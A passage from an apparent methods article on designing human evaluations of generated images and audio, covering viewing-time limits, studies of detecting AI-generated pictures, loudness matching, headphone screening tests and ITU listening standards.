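Simpler methods may miss such fine differences. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) reports that rating pictures alongside their originals did not reliably reproduce the fine-grained AIC-3 scores. Automatic measures are not an easy substitute either. In *JPEG AIC2026*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) applied 36 of them to 9,618 compressed pictures and found that they disagreed more as the steps in quality became smaller, especially for compression programs based on machine learning, which can add plausible detail that was not in the original.

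### When there is no original

AIC-3 became an international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Subjective quality assessment of high-fidelity images* (2026). It applies to compression damage and not necessarily to other faults. It measures fidelity, which is closeness to a source image, and distinguishes this from appeal, which is how pleasing a picture is regardless of any source. A picture generated from a text prompt has no source image, so it has no fidelity in this sense.

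Without an original, there is no value of v to subtract, so amplification is impossible. Flickering between two pictures of a fox would mostly show that the foxes stand in different places. Zoom still works, but the gain that Men and colleagues measured may not apply, because their raters always had the original for comparison. Someone judging a generated face has only a general idea of skin to compare it with, and may confuse pores with noise. No study described here has measured the gain from zoom without an original.

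Some evaluations of generated images do have a reference. In image editing, raters can flicker between the input picture and the edited one to check the areas that should stay unchanged. When researchers add a grid to a clean picture to test their raters, the clean picture is the original, so they can use the whole AIC-3 procedure to measure how visible the grid is. Flicker may also help compare a generator before and after reward training, since the same prompt and random start may produce two pictures similar enough for it to show where they differ. It won't show which is better, so raters would still have to judge those areas in still pictures.

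### Detection and preference

Critics reasonably object that magnification makes raters punish faults that nobody would notice. Men and colleagues quote an earlier assessment that flicker highlights differences "regardless of whether they are noticeable in the absence of a reference". If votes on enlarged crops go directly into a reward model, a generator may learn to favor clean skin pores over an attractive composition.

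A detection test measures whether people can find a fault when they look for it, while a preference test measures whether they would choose the picture without it. Suppose that raters viewing pictures at double size report a grid in 70 per cent of the pictures that have one and in 10 per cent of those that don't. At normal size, the figures are 12 and 10 per cent. The grid is easy to find under magnification but nearly invisible at normal size. Only a separate preference vote on whole pictures can show whether it affects anyone's choice. It might do so even at normal size, since a picture can look slightly harsh to someone who couldn't say why.

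A study can therefore use magnified views to label faults and keep those labels separate from the preference votes. How much each should count toward a reward depends on the viewing conditions the reward is meant to represent.

The set of pictures should also include some without faults, to measure how often raters report faults that aren't there. In another experiment by Men and colleagues, people saw a picture beside its original and rated the damage from 0 (imperceptible) to 4 (very annoying). Some of the "damaged" pictures were exact copies of the original, yet their average rating was above 1, with or without magnification. The researchers suspect that people expected to find damage and were reluctant to report none. Raters looking for faults in generated pictures may behave the same way.

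## Setting how long an image is seen

Magnification helps only if raters have time to look around the picture. The eye picks up fine detail only near the point where it rests, so people take in a picture through a series of brief looks, called fixations, several times a second. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tracked people's gaze during paired choices, the picture people chose received 10.7 fixations in 2.30 seconds, or about a fifth of a second each.

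At that rate, a one-second view allows four or five fixations. The sharpest part of the visual field is only about 2 degrees wide, while a 1,024-pixel picture on the 27-inch monitor in the earlier example is about 19 degrees wide and 19 high. Covering all of it would take about

(19 / 2)² ≈ 90 fixations

or nearly 20 seconds. Nobody scans a picture that methodically, and large faults are visible well away from the centre of gaze. Still, someone who votes after a second has examined very little of the picture closely.

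### What a first glance gives

In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007) showed 22 students 90 grey photographs of everyday scenes, each for 27 to 500 milliseconds. A patterned image, called a mask, immediately replaced each photograph to stop the visual system from processing it further. The students then typed what they had seen, and five other people checked the descriptions against a list of 105 attributes. The students needed less time to perceive shape and shading than to perceive objects or the type of scene. At 500 milliseconds, they could nearly always tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

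Very crude distinctions need even less time. *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes* cites experiments in which people told natural scenes from man-made ones after 16 milliseconds. According to *To Grasp the World at a Glance*, people who view a scene for 20 to 100 milliseconds get its main theme but miss many details and often can't identify particular objects. The first impression can guide attention towards areas of interest, so viewers of a generated portrait probably look at the face first and at a hand at the edge later or not at all.

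Raters should notice an image's layout, subject and overall colour almost at once, but they need to look directly at many generator faults to see them. *Web pages* points out that text may not be readable at a glance, so a rater can mistake a garbled shop sign for real lettering. A rater also has to look at the right spot to notice that a rucksack strap merges into a jacket.

Errors in shadows can be hard to spot, even for people who are looking for them. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* describes an experiment by Farid and Bravo with computer-drawn scenes. When shadows ran in opposite directions, people spotted the conflict nearly every time, but with subtler conflicts they did only slightly better than chance. In the seven experiments in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, people also had limited ability to detect errors, and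 how well they did depended partly on the size of the error.

Longer viewing doesn't help people notice an anomaly if they spend the time looking at other parts of the video. In an example from *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), viewers who mistook a generated clip for a real one had looked more at areas outside the anomaly.

### Appeal at a glance

Judgements of beauty change little with viewing time. In *Dynamic neural representations of scene beauty are relatively unaffected by stimulus timing* (Nara, Becker and colleagues, 2026), 29 people rated the beauty of 100 photographs after seeing each for 100 milliseconds. Their average ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of another group, who had seen each of the same photographs for 1,450 milliseconds.

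Two features of the experiment favour a high correlation. Beauty varied widely across the set, because half the photographs had earlier been rated very beautiful and the other half had not. People also saw each photograph seven times, for a total of 0.7 seconds, with a plain interval instead of a mask after each showing.

Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017) tested longer times in *Beauty at a glance*. They showed 21 people pictures for 1, 6, 15 or 30 seconds, including some that the participants had brought as "movingly beautiful", and let them suck sweets for the same lengths of time. The correlation between duration and the final beauty rating was only 0.10. But the participants already knew the pictures they had brought, which may have helped them judge those pictures in one second.

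Results with other material are similar. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* reports that people who saw an artwork for one second said they had barely noticed it, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those made after a longer view. In *The Power of Shape*, people chose between pairs of shapes or diagrams, and the beauty ratings derived from their choices were broadly similar at two presentation times.

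There are exceptions at very short viewing times. *Contrast Effect of Facial Attractiveness in Groups* reports that unattractive faces shown alone scored higher after 500 milliseconds than after 1,000, while attractive ones scored lower. A brief view may therefore narrow the gap in scores between attractive and unattractive faces. But *Reassessing the curvature effect in tables and chairs* cites earlier findings that people favour curved objects more when they see them briefly.

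Longer viewing can also let attitudes unrelated to an image's faults influence ratings. *Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which all the artworks were made by AI and only the label naming the creator varied. The bias against work labelled as AI-made was much smaller when conditions favoured quick, automatic judgement. Raters who compare two generators usually know that both images are generated, so this bias should affect the two systems about equally.

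If people judge generated pictures as they judged these photographs and artworks, a vote after one second of viewing reflects most of a picture's appeal but misses many of its faults. Such brief viewing would favour a generator whose pictures are striking but flawed. The aesthetic studies can't confirm this, because their pictures had no generator faults.

### Random display times for generated pictures

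The best evidence on generated pictures comes from a public website where visitors judged whether pictures were real. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues describe the study in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. Its main phase, from February to June 2024, collected 539,749 answers from 37,568 people. The pictures were 149 photographs and 450 images generated by Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

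After a visitor had answered five untimed questions, the site gave each new picture a random display time. It displayed the limit in advance, and the visitor clicked a button to reveal the picture. Because the times were assigned at random, differences in results between display times can't come from careful people choosing to look for longer.

| Display time | Correct answers on generated pictures | Generated pictures identified below chance |
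|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | About 82% | 17% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so people gained 22 of their eventual 32 points over chance in the first second. Accuracy rose much more for some individual pictures. The researchers single out three fakes that most people took for photographs after 1 second but identified correctly after 20, with accuracy rising from 38 to 65 per cent, from 44 to 82 and from 27 to 70.

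The downward trend in the last column is more trustworthy than the exact shares. If people correctly identified 43 per cent of the pictures less than half the time, they must have averaged at least 89 per cent on the others to reach 72 per cent overall, which is possible but unlikely. Elsewhere, Kamali and colleagues describe the 17 per cent as pictures that people misclassified at rates consistent with guessing, so the count may include pictures that people identified correctly close to half the time.

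The choice of pictures probably makes viewing time look more important than it would be for ordinary output. The researchers picked the 450 from more than 3,000, keeping those that did not look generated at first glance. They then excluded pictures that people identified more than 90 per cent of the time, which removed 68 generated pictures and 4 photographs. They also dropped answers from people who failed an attention check and answers about pictures that people had already seen. Visitors learned the correct answer after every picture, so they may have become better at finding faults than untrained raters.

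For the analysis by type of artefact, the researchers labelled only the 218 generated pictures with accuracy below 80 per cent.

| Type of artefact | Example | 1 second | 5 seconds | Improvement from 1 second to unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, an overlong neck | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, a cinematic look | 60% | 63% | 11% |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, garbled text | 55% | 60% | 18% |

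Extra viewing time helped people most with functional artefacts. Kamali and colleagues explain that these artefacts often lie away from the main subject, and that spotting them requires knowing how the object should look. Visitors' comments suggest that many people missed them. Functional artefacts appeared in 58.7 per cent of the labelled pictures but were mentioned in only 21 per cent of the comments, while anatomical artefacts appeared in 51.4 per cent of the pictures and were mentioned in 61 per cent of the comments. The comparison is rough, because the comments also covered easier pictures and a language model sorted them into types.

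### Newer generators and voluntary time

These pictures date from 2024, and no study of newer generators appears to have repeated the experiment with random display times. Two later studies recorded how long people chose to look.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on portraits from Midjourney v7 mixed with real photographs. They were right 54 per cent of the time and took 7.3 seconds per picture on average. Quick answers were close to chance, and accuracy rose with longer viewing. But in Kim and Kim (2026), *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, 1,664 people averaged 85 per cent accuracy on real portraits and ones from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Picture selection may explain much of the gap, since Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results.

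Neither study measures the effect of extra viewing time. A person may answer quickly because a fault is obvious, or slowly because they can't find one. In the study by Kim and Kim, people were faster when they correctly identified a portrait as generated than when they correctly identified one as real, and the pattern reversed for wrong answers. Response time therefore depends on the picture and the answer as well as on the viewer's patience. Computer users were 3.65 percentage points more accurate than phone users, but people chose their own devices, so the difference can't be attributed to the screen alone.

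How long people need to look at newer generated images is an open question. Longer viewing could matter more as obvious faults become rarer, because the remaining ones are harder to find, or it could stop helping if no visible faults remain. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking research, found that detection became harder as synthetic content grew more realistic and had fewer visible anomalies.

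### HYPE and the cost of a short limit

An older test, *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), used viewing time as the score. It measured how briefly people could see a picture and still tell whether it was real. It tested generative adversarial networks, then the leading type of image generator.

In the timed version, a picture appeared for 500 milliseconds, followed by four masks of 30 milliseconds each. The viewer answered "real" or "fake" and learned whether the answer was right. Correct answers shortened later exposures and wrong ones lengthened them, between limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. This procedure, called a staircase, settles around the exposure at which the viewer is right 75 per cent of the time. A generator gets a higher score if viewers need longer exposures to reach that accuracy.

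Anyone who copies the method should check the size of the steps. If the time changes after every answer, a 75 per cent target requires a wrong answer to lengthen the exposure by three times as much as a correct one shortens it:

0.75 × 10 ms = 0.25 × 30 ms

The paper gives the steps the other way round, with increases of 10 milliseconds and decreases of 30. If applied after every answer, those steps would reduce the viewing time to the minimum for a viewer with 75 per cent accuracy.

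The untimed version showed each viewer 50 real and 50 generated pictures and counted the viewer's errors. It took ten minutes and cost about $60 per generator, compared with an hour and $360 for the timed version. Thirty people tested each generator in each version. The table shows the results for faces 64 pixels wide.

| Generator | Viewing time needed | Errors with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
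| StyleGAN | 439 ms | 50.7% |
| ProGAN | 364 ms | 40.3% |
| BEGAN | About 100 ms | 10.0% |
| WGAN-GP | About 100 ms | 3.8% |

The timed and untimed tests ranked the generators in the same order, except that BEGAN and WGAN-GP tied for last in the timed test. People recognised images from both as fake so quickly that both ended up at the shortest display time allowed. Zhou and colleagues did not go lower because browsers can't reliably show images that briefly. In the untimed test, people made fewer mistakes with one of the two generators than with the other.

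On faces 1,024 pixels wide, the best version of StyleGAN fooled people much less often, with an error rate of 27.6 per cent against 50.7 per cent on the 64-pixel faces. This difference can't be attributed to size alone, because the two figures come from different collections of photographs, with a separately trained StyleGAN and different real faces for comparison in each. At 64 pixels, people also mistook 39.3 per cent of the real faces for fakes. Measuring the effect of size would require showing the same large faces, real and generated, at both sizes.

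### What gaze shows about paired choices

People see one picture at a time in real-or-fake tests, but usually two when they vote on which they prefer. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded 1,800 such votes, 60 from each participant. Participants looked about equally at both pictures until roughly a second before they voted, then looked increasingly at the one they were about to choose. In about 80 per cent of votes, they were looking at that picture when they voted.

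A simple statistical model that used the last place people looked predicted their choice correctly 76 per cent of the time. When the last look was left out, measures such as viewing time and the number of fixations still predicted the choice 68 per cent of the time. The first place people looked did not predict the choice, so the preference seems to have developed during the comparison.

The number of times people looked back and forth between the pictures also distinguished high-confidence votes from the rest with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for response time and 55 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. People switched 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. A slow vote is therefore a poor sign of either care or doubt, and researchers who discard quick votes may be removing easy decisions.

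People look longer at what they prefer, but Papadopoulos and colleagues cite evidence that looking at something can also make people more likely to choose it. This could favor images that stay in the comparison for several rounds in Pick-a-Pic.

The study also doesn't show whether people would have voted differently with less time, since nobody had a time limit. A shift of gaze in the last second before a vote doesn't mean that a one-second view is enough.

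### From detection to preference

None of the detection results measure win rates. A person may recognise a generated portrait by its glossy skin and prefer it for that reason, or notice a slack guitar string and not care.

Suppose that generator A makes the more attractive pictures but leaves a fault that B doesn't. Let n be the share of raters who notice the fault, u the share who choose A when they haven't noticed it, and v the share who choose A when they have. A's win rate is then

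W = (1 − n) × u + n × v

With invented values of 60 per cent for u and 30 per cent for v, A wins 54 per cent of the votes if a fifth of raters notice the fault, and 45 per cent if half of them do. A longer view that raised n from a fifth to a half would therefore reverse the ranking. But if raters who notice the fault don't mind it, v is also 60 per cent, and A's win rate stays at 60 per cent however long raters look.

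Detection experiments give only a rough idea of how n changes with viewing time, because some correct answers are guesses and people searching for fakes look more closely than people choosing a favourite. They don't measure v. An experiment that randomly varied viewing time in preference votes on generated pictures would measure the change in W directly, but none appears to have been published.

### Time limits, minimum times and voluntary time

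In a study, "ten seconds per image" could mean that the image disappeared after ten seconds, that participants could not vote sooner, or that they happened to take that long. Researchers set the time only in the first two cases.

| Setting | What the software does | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Removes the picture after a set time, then waits for the vote | Actual time on screen; time from removal to vote |
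| Minimum time | Blocks the vote until a set time has passed | The minimum; any extra time; whether the page stayed visible |
| Voluntary time | Leaves the picture up until the rater votes | Time from display to vote for every item; any replacement of one picture in a pair |

When viewing time is limited, the software should load the picture fully before it starts the clock, so that a slow connection doesn't use up part of the viewing time. Very short viewing times must also be a whole number of screen refreshes. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second can show a picture for 100 milliseconds (six refreshes), but not for 90. A mask is useful when the picture is shown for a fraction of a second, and matters much less when people have several seconds. Raters should have as long as they like to answer after the picture disappears, so that the limit applies only to viewing.

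Raters need more time to judge a pair of pictures than a single one. A five-second limit leaves at most 2.5 seconds for each picture, and less if raters must also read a prompt. In the gaze study, people spent only 4.4 of their 11 seconds fixating on the two pictures. They presumably spent most of the rest reading the prompt and moving their eyes. Showing the prompt before the pictures makes the time limit easier to interpret. If the pictures appear one after the other, they should be shown for the same length of time and in random order.

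A minimum viewing time prevents instant votes without limiting how long raters can look. In *Let's put a smile on that face*, for example, each portrait appeared six seconds before the rating scale and stayed on screen afterward. But a rater can still look at something else during those six seconds.

Letting participants choose how long to look at an image suits a study of how people behave when nobody hurries them. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), participants could examine each picture on a desktop computer for as long as they wanted and zoom in with the browser. Participants given this freedom still may not look closely, so researchers have to log what they did. Average session times, such as Rapidata's, are too coarse for this.

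The median time is usually a better summary than the mean. If nine raters take 4 seconds and a tenth leaves the page open for five minutes, the mean is 33.6 seconds and the median is 4. Reporting the fastest and slowest tenths as well shows how many votes came from a glance.

One or two seconds per picture is a reasonable starting point for a casual condition, but feeds differ, so the designer should use measured viewing times where they exist. For scrutiny, the 2024 results support allowing at least 20 seconds per picture, since accuracy improved little beyond that. If 20 seconds were compulsory, viewing 200 pairs would take 200 × 40 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, not counting voting. A minimum of about five seconds per picture with no upper limit requires much less time, and the test with added faults can show whether it is enough.

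## Setting up listening: headphones, loudspeakers, loudness and noise

What a rater hears depends on the device, its volume setting, the headphones or loudspeakers, and the room. A phone speaker can't play a deep bass note, and the noise of a fan may mask a faint hiss. Extra time and replays don't help raters hear sounds that are lost in these ways.

### What each playback chain hides

| Fault | Where raters easily miss it | Reason |
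|---|---|---|
| Hiss, faint metallic ringing | Noisy room | Noise at similar frequencies covers it |
| Missing or rumbling bass | Phone and laptop speakers | They barely reproduce low notes, whatever the file contains |
| Instruments in the wrong place, mismatched left and right channels | Single speaker, single earbud | The rater hears one channel, or both added together |
| Pre-echo, smeared consonants | Low volume, echoing room | The faint part becomes inaudible, or the room's own echo covers it |

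Pre-echo is noise that spreads to just before a sharp sound, such as a drum hit. It comes from codecs, the programs that compress audio. Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced pre-echo and other codec faults to build *ODAQ*, a collection of rated audio that excludes synthesised speech. Many generators use a machine-learning codec to produce their final sound, so similar smearing is plausible, but *ODAQ* doesn't show how often it happens.

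Turning down the volume can hide a fault without making the music hard to hear. In an invented example, a drum reaches the ear at 78 decibels (dB) and the pre-echo before it at 38 dB. With 30 dB of room noise at the same frequencies, an attentive listener might notice the pre-echo. If the listener turns the volume down by 20 dB, the drum is still clear at 58 dB, but the pre-echo drops to 18 dB, well below the noise.

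The loss of bass is easier to measure. Wycisk, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *The Headphone and Loudspeaker Test–Part II*, tested which low tones 211 people could hear on their own equipment. A 60-hertz tone, close to the lowest notes of a bass guitar, was audible to 90 per cent of headphone users, 76 per cent of people with freestanding loudspeakers and 37 per cent of laptop users. The laptop figure may be too high, because about a fifth of laptop users also passed the test at 20 hertz, which laptop speakers can't reproduce. They were probably hearing a by-product of the laptop's sound processing.

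Playing stereo through one speaker adds the two channels together, which can hide a fault or create one. If the right channel is an inverted copy of the left, the two cancel, so an instrument that sounds strangely placed on headphones disappears.

The choice of equipment can therefore favour one generator over another. If music generator A produces weak bass and generator B produces hiss, laptop speakers in a quiet room hide A's fault and expose B's. Good headphones on a noisy train may do the opposite.

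### Matching loudness

Researchers should make the competing clips equally loud before choosing equipment. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for reviewers of speech-synthesis papers, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) warn that differences in volume affect ratings of naturalness. They do not give a figure for the size of the effect.

The louder clip is likely to benefit for two reasons. First, the ear is less sensitive to bass and high treble at low volumes, so turning a clip up makes it sound fuller as well as louder. Second, if one clip is 3 dB louder than the other, it is also 3 dB further above any noise in the room, and hearing the words more easily may make the voice seem better. However, too much volume can be uncomfortable or make a small speaker distort.

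To match the loudness of two clips, researchers measure each one and adjust it to a common target. They often measure music in LUFS (loudness units relative to full scale), a scale that weights frequencies roughly as the ear does. Torcoli and colleagues set all their clips to −23 LUFS. For speech, Cooper and colleagues suggest a free program called sv56, which measures the level only while someone is speaking. A plain average would include the pauses, so it would underestimate a slow speaker's loudness and lead researchers to turn that voice up too far.

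The change in level, in decibels, gives the number by which to multiply every sample in the file:

multiplier = 10^(change / 20)

A clip at −20 LUFS needs a change of −3 dB to reach −23 LUFS, which means multiplying its samples by about 0.71. Turning the louder clip down is safer than turning the quieter one up, because the peaks of a raised clip may exceed the file's maximum level and distort. Loudness matching should be the last processing step, since trimming or converting a file can change its level.

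Two clips with the same measured loudness can still sound unequally loud. Under ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), which sets the rules for the widely used MUSHRA listening test, a group of skilled listeners therefore agrees by ear on the level of each excerpt before the test. Raters may later adjust the volume between excerpts, within 4 dB of a reference level, but not while they compare versions of the same excerpt.

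If software matches the loudness of every clip, raters won't notice when a speech generator reads one sentence loudly and the next softly. Researchers who want to catch this fault can run a separate test with longer passages, matched only for overall loudness.

A study can also measure its own loudness bias by including pairs in which both clips are the same but one plays 2 dB louder. If raters choose the louder copy 58 per cent of the time, a generator that wins 58 per cent of its comparisons while playing 2 dB louder may have no other advantage. The bias matters more when the votes will train a reward model. If the clips aren't matched for loudness, the model could learn to score louder audio higher, and the generator could then raise its score by producing louder audio.

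### Headphones and loudspeakers compared

In *Vocal effort modeling in neural TTS*, Raitio, Petkov and colleagues (2022) tested ways to make synthetic voices easier to understand in noise. Each of 41 people heard 720 sentences once, with steady noise or another speaker's voice mixed into the recording, and typed the words. Headphone users recognised 42.5 per cent of the main words, earbud users 37.9 per cent and loudspeaker users 32.8 per cent.

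The researchers don't describe assigning the devices at random, and only about six or seven people used loudspeakers. Some of the gap may therefore reflect who those people were or how noisy their rooms were. Recognising words is also a different task from judging quality.

In a second test, 68 people rated the same voices for quality, without added noise. Thirty-three used headphones and 35 used loudspeakers, a split that would suit a comparison of devices. But Raitio and colleagues report only the combined scores and didn't include the device in their statistical analysis of this test. The published results therefore don't show whether headphones changed the ratings or the ranking of the systems.

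The systems ranked differently in the two tests. The voice that was most intelligible in noise had boosted middle frequencies and a reduced difference between loud and soft sounds, while listeners in quiet gave the unmodified voice the highest quality scores. Because the tests differed in both the noise and the question asked, the change in ranking can't be attributed to noise alone. Still, the results suggest that a voice preferred in a silent booth may not be the best one for a busy street.

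The earlier experiment with 22 listeners in noisy and silent rooms tested the effect of room noise itself, but it doesn't show how much a noisy room changes preferences between modern voice generators.

Groups of listeners can give different scores even when they use the same equipment. Torcoli and colleagues tested experts in Germany and the United States, using the same model of headphones in acoustically damped rooms. The American group scored deliberately muffled clips about 6 to 12 points out of 100 higher than the German group did. For clips with missing frequency bands, the two groups' averages were almost identical. The researchers suggest that the groups may have understood labels such as "good" and "poor" differently. Listeners also chose their own volume, which could have contributed.

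### Checking for headphones

Headphones block some outside noise and keep the room's echoes out of the sound, as *Web-based psychoacoustics* points out. They also keep the left and right channels apart. But asking remote raters to wear them is not enough. In *An online headphone screening test based on dichotic pitch*, Milne, Bianco and colleagues (2020) told 100 paid online participants that headphones were compulsory, yet estimated from the test results that about 40 per cent didn't wear them, had unsuitable equipment or were somewhere noisy.

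Two short tests can detect many of these cases. Woods and colleagues published the opposite-phase test in 2017:

1. The listener hears three low tones, each lasting one second, and picks the quietest.
2. One tone is normal, and another is 6 dB quieter. The third is as strong as the normal tone, but its right channel is an upside-down copy of its left.
3. On headphones, each ear receives only one channel, so nothing cancels. The listener correctly picks the tone that is 6 dB quieter.
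4. On loudspeakers, the two channels of the third tone partly cancel in the air. It often sounds quietest, and the listener picks it by mistake.
5. The test has six rounds, and the usual pass mark is five.

A person who wears a single earbud or sits very close to one loudspeaker can pass this test, because one channel is enough to hear which tone is quieter.

Milne and colleagues based their alternative on the Huggins pitch, a tone that exists only in the listener's perception:

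1. The listener hears three one-second bursts of noise and picks the one that contains a faint tone.
2. Two of the bursts are identical in both channels. In the third, a narrow band around 600 hertz is upside down in one channel.
3. Neither channel contains a tone. On headphones, the brain compares the signals from the two ears and perceives one.
4. On loudspeakers, both channels reach both ears and mix, so the tone usually weakens or disappears.
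5. The test has six rounds, and the researchers recommend requiring six correct answers.

Someone who guesses has a one in three chance in each round, so the chance of six correct guesses is

(1/3)⁶ = 1/729

or about 0.14 per cent. In practice, 20 per cent of loudspeaker users passed. They were probably not guessing. A person who sits close to two loudspeakers and exactly between them can hear the tone.

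These rates come from 100 people, mostly contacts in hearing research, who took each test once on headphones and once on loudspeakers. The order of the four sessions varied from person to person. To interpret a pass, researchers also need to know how many raters were wearing headphones in the first place. With h for that share, and p and q for the pass rates of headphone and loudspeaker users, the share of passing raters who really have headphones is

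h × p / (h × p + (1 − h) × q)

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to two cases. The 60 per cent figure follows from the estimate by Milne and colleagues. The 18 per cent figure is the share of headphone users that Wycisk and colleagues found among 1,194 people they had not asked to wear headphones.

| Test and pass mark | Headphone users who pass | Loudspeaker users who pass | Passing raters on headphones, if 60% wear them | The same, if 18% wear them |
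|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite-phase, 5 of 6 | 86% | 42% | 75% | 31% |
| Opposite-phase, 6 of 6 | 70% | 31% | 77% | 33% |
| Huggins, 6 of 6 | 81% | 20% | 86% | 47% |
| Both, 6 of 6 | 60% | 7% | 93% | 65% |

If researchers don't ask for headphones, more than half of those who pass the Huggins test may be using loudspeakers. Requiring raters to pass both tests lowers the share of loudspeaker users but rejects 40 per cent of headphone users. If 60 per cent of recruits use headphones, a study needs about 89 recruits to get 50 who pass the Huggins test, and about 129 to get 50 who pass both.

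Wycisk and colleagues retested the opposite-phase method and got similar results. With a pass mark of five correct answers, 92.5 per cent of headphone users and 42 per cent of loudspeaker users passed. They recommend asking people what they are using before revealing which device the study requires. Those who report headphones can start the study without taking the test, while the others are asked to switch to headphones and then take it. This avoids rejecting headphone users who would have failed the test, but it depends on their first answer being true.

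Listeners can pass a headphone test with poor headphones, and they can fail it while wearing headphones if cheap equipment leaks sound between channels. Hearing loss can also affect the result. In *Development of an adaptive test of musical scene analysis abilities*, people with severe hearing loss struggled with the Huggins test, so only listeners with normal hearing had to pass it. A study of voices for older users could lose many relevant raters if it required everyone to pass.

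Wycisk and colleagues excluded phones and tablets, and warn that the closely spaced speakers on these devices may affect some of the tests. They also excluded 187 people because of single-channel playback, swapped channels or unclear answers to a stereo check. That check is worth copying for music. Listeners hear a sound on one side and report where it came from, then do the same for the other side.

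### Setting the volume and checking the room

A web page can't normally read a device's volume setting, so remote raters have to set the volume by ear. In *Age-related deficits in dip-listening evident for isolated sentences*, people listened to 15 seconds of noise with the same average level as the test sentences, chose a comfortable volume, and were then told not to change it. Milne and colleagues instead asked listeners to choose the highest volume that was still comfortable. Raters should hear more faint faults with the second instruction, so a study needs to report the wording it used.

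For laboratory tests of very small faults, ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) recommends keeping background noise at or below the NR 10 curve, which sets a limit for each frequency band, and never letting it exceed NR 15. Few homes are that quiet. The limits also apply to headphone tests, since headphones don't block all outside sound.

Researchers running remote tests can ask raters about noise, but testing what raters can hear is more informative. They could add hiss to a clean speech recording at several levels and ask raters which of two copies is cleaner. If raters can reliably pick out hiss only when it is at most 40 dB weaker than the speech, their votes won't reflect a generator's hiss that is 50 dB weaker. The result depends on the headphones, volume, room and hearing together, so researchers needn't measure each separately.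 Repeating a few pairs midway through the session would show whether the surroundings had become noisier.

### Training raters and choosing a standard

The ITU's test for small faults requires expert listeners who know the artefacts under study. During training, they should preferably meet in small groups and discuss what they hear. MUSHRA also requires training, in which raters hear the full range of faults and all the test clips.

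Training affects whom the results represent. The ITU notes that most inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to artefacts after frequent exposure. That helps in studies meant to find faults, but raters who have spent half an hour learning to recognise metallic ringing no longer listen like people playing a clip on their phones. If a study is meant to reflect casual listening, it is better to teach raters only how to use the rating page.

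Raters' scores also depend on the range of clips they hear. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, had new listeners rate only the 11 best-rated systems from a test of 187. One system's MOS fell by 1.28 points on a five-point scale. Training clips could shift scores in a similar way, so every rater should hear the same ones.

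Three ITU standards cover most of the choices in a listening test. BS.1116 covers tests for small faults, BS.1534 defines MUSHRA, and P.808 covers speech tests with remote crowd workers.

| | BS.1116 | BS.1534 (MUSHRA) | P.808 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Faults that are hard to detect | Medium and large faults | Speech quality, rated remotely |
| Raters | Trained experts | Trained, experienced listeners | Crowd workers who pass qualification checks |
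| What they hear | The original, then a hidden copy of it and the test clip in random order | The original, a hidden copy, two muffled versions and all the systems | Single clips, or clips with a reference |
| Equipment | Studio headphones or loudspeakers | The same, with one type for all raters | The rater's own |
| Room noise | NR 10 preferred, NR 15 at most | The same | The rater's own surroundings |

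ITU's BS.1116 notes that some faults are clearer on headphones and others on loudspeakers, and recommends a preliminary test to choose between them. It recommends loudspeakers for faults in the stereo image. It accepts a finding of "no difference" only if the researchers show that their test could have detected one, for example by including faults that experts are known to hear.

MUSHRA tests include a hidden copy of the original and two muffled versions, called anchors, which help researchers check the raters. Raters score every version from 0 to 100, and researchers exclude anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 in more than 15 per cent of trials. The anchors, one with nothing above 3.5 kilohertz and the other with nothing above 7 kilohertz, show how raters use the lower part of the scale.

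These checks are hard to transfer to generated audio. A song made from a text prompt has no original to compare it with. A synthetic voice may have a human recording of the same sentence, but it can differ from that recording in rhythm or emphasis without being worse. Cooper and colleagues say that a true MUSHRA test doesn't exist for synthetic speech, because there are no anchors, and call the tests used instead "MUSHRA-like". The standard anchors are also only recordings with the treble removed, while a generator may add metallic ringing. ITU says anchors should ideally resemble the faults under test, so a researcher could make one by adding ringing of a known strength to a clean recording.

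P.808 is the closest fit for most online speech studies. It adds qualification, training and check questions to the telephone industry's older rating tests. According to the software company Fora Soft, the ITU's validation work found that P.808 results correlate strongly with laboratory results. That supports using P.808 to rank speech systems that differ clearly, but it is weaker support for using it to distinguish between two excellent voice generators.

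### What speech studies and arenas leave out

A paper can follow current guidance without describing its playback chain. Cooper and colleagues say that a speech paper should report at least the numbers of listeners, clips and ratings, the question, the scale and the statistical test. Their list doesn't include headphones, volume or room noise. In their own study, Cooper and Yamagishi say that the listening environment influences MOS, and they used clips with matched levels. Their questionnaire covered age, gender, hearing and dialect, but they don't describe the playback equipment.

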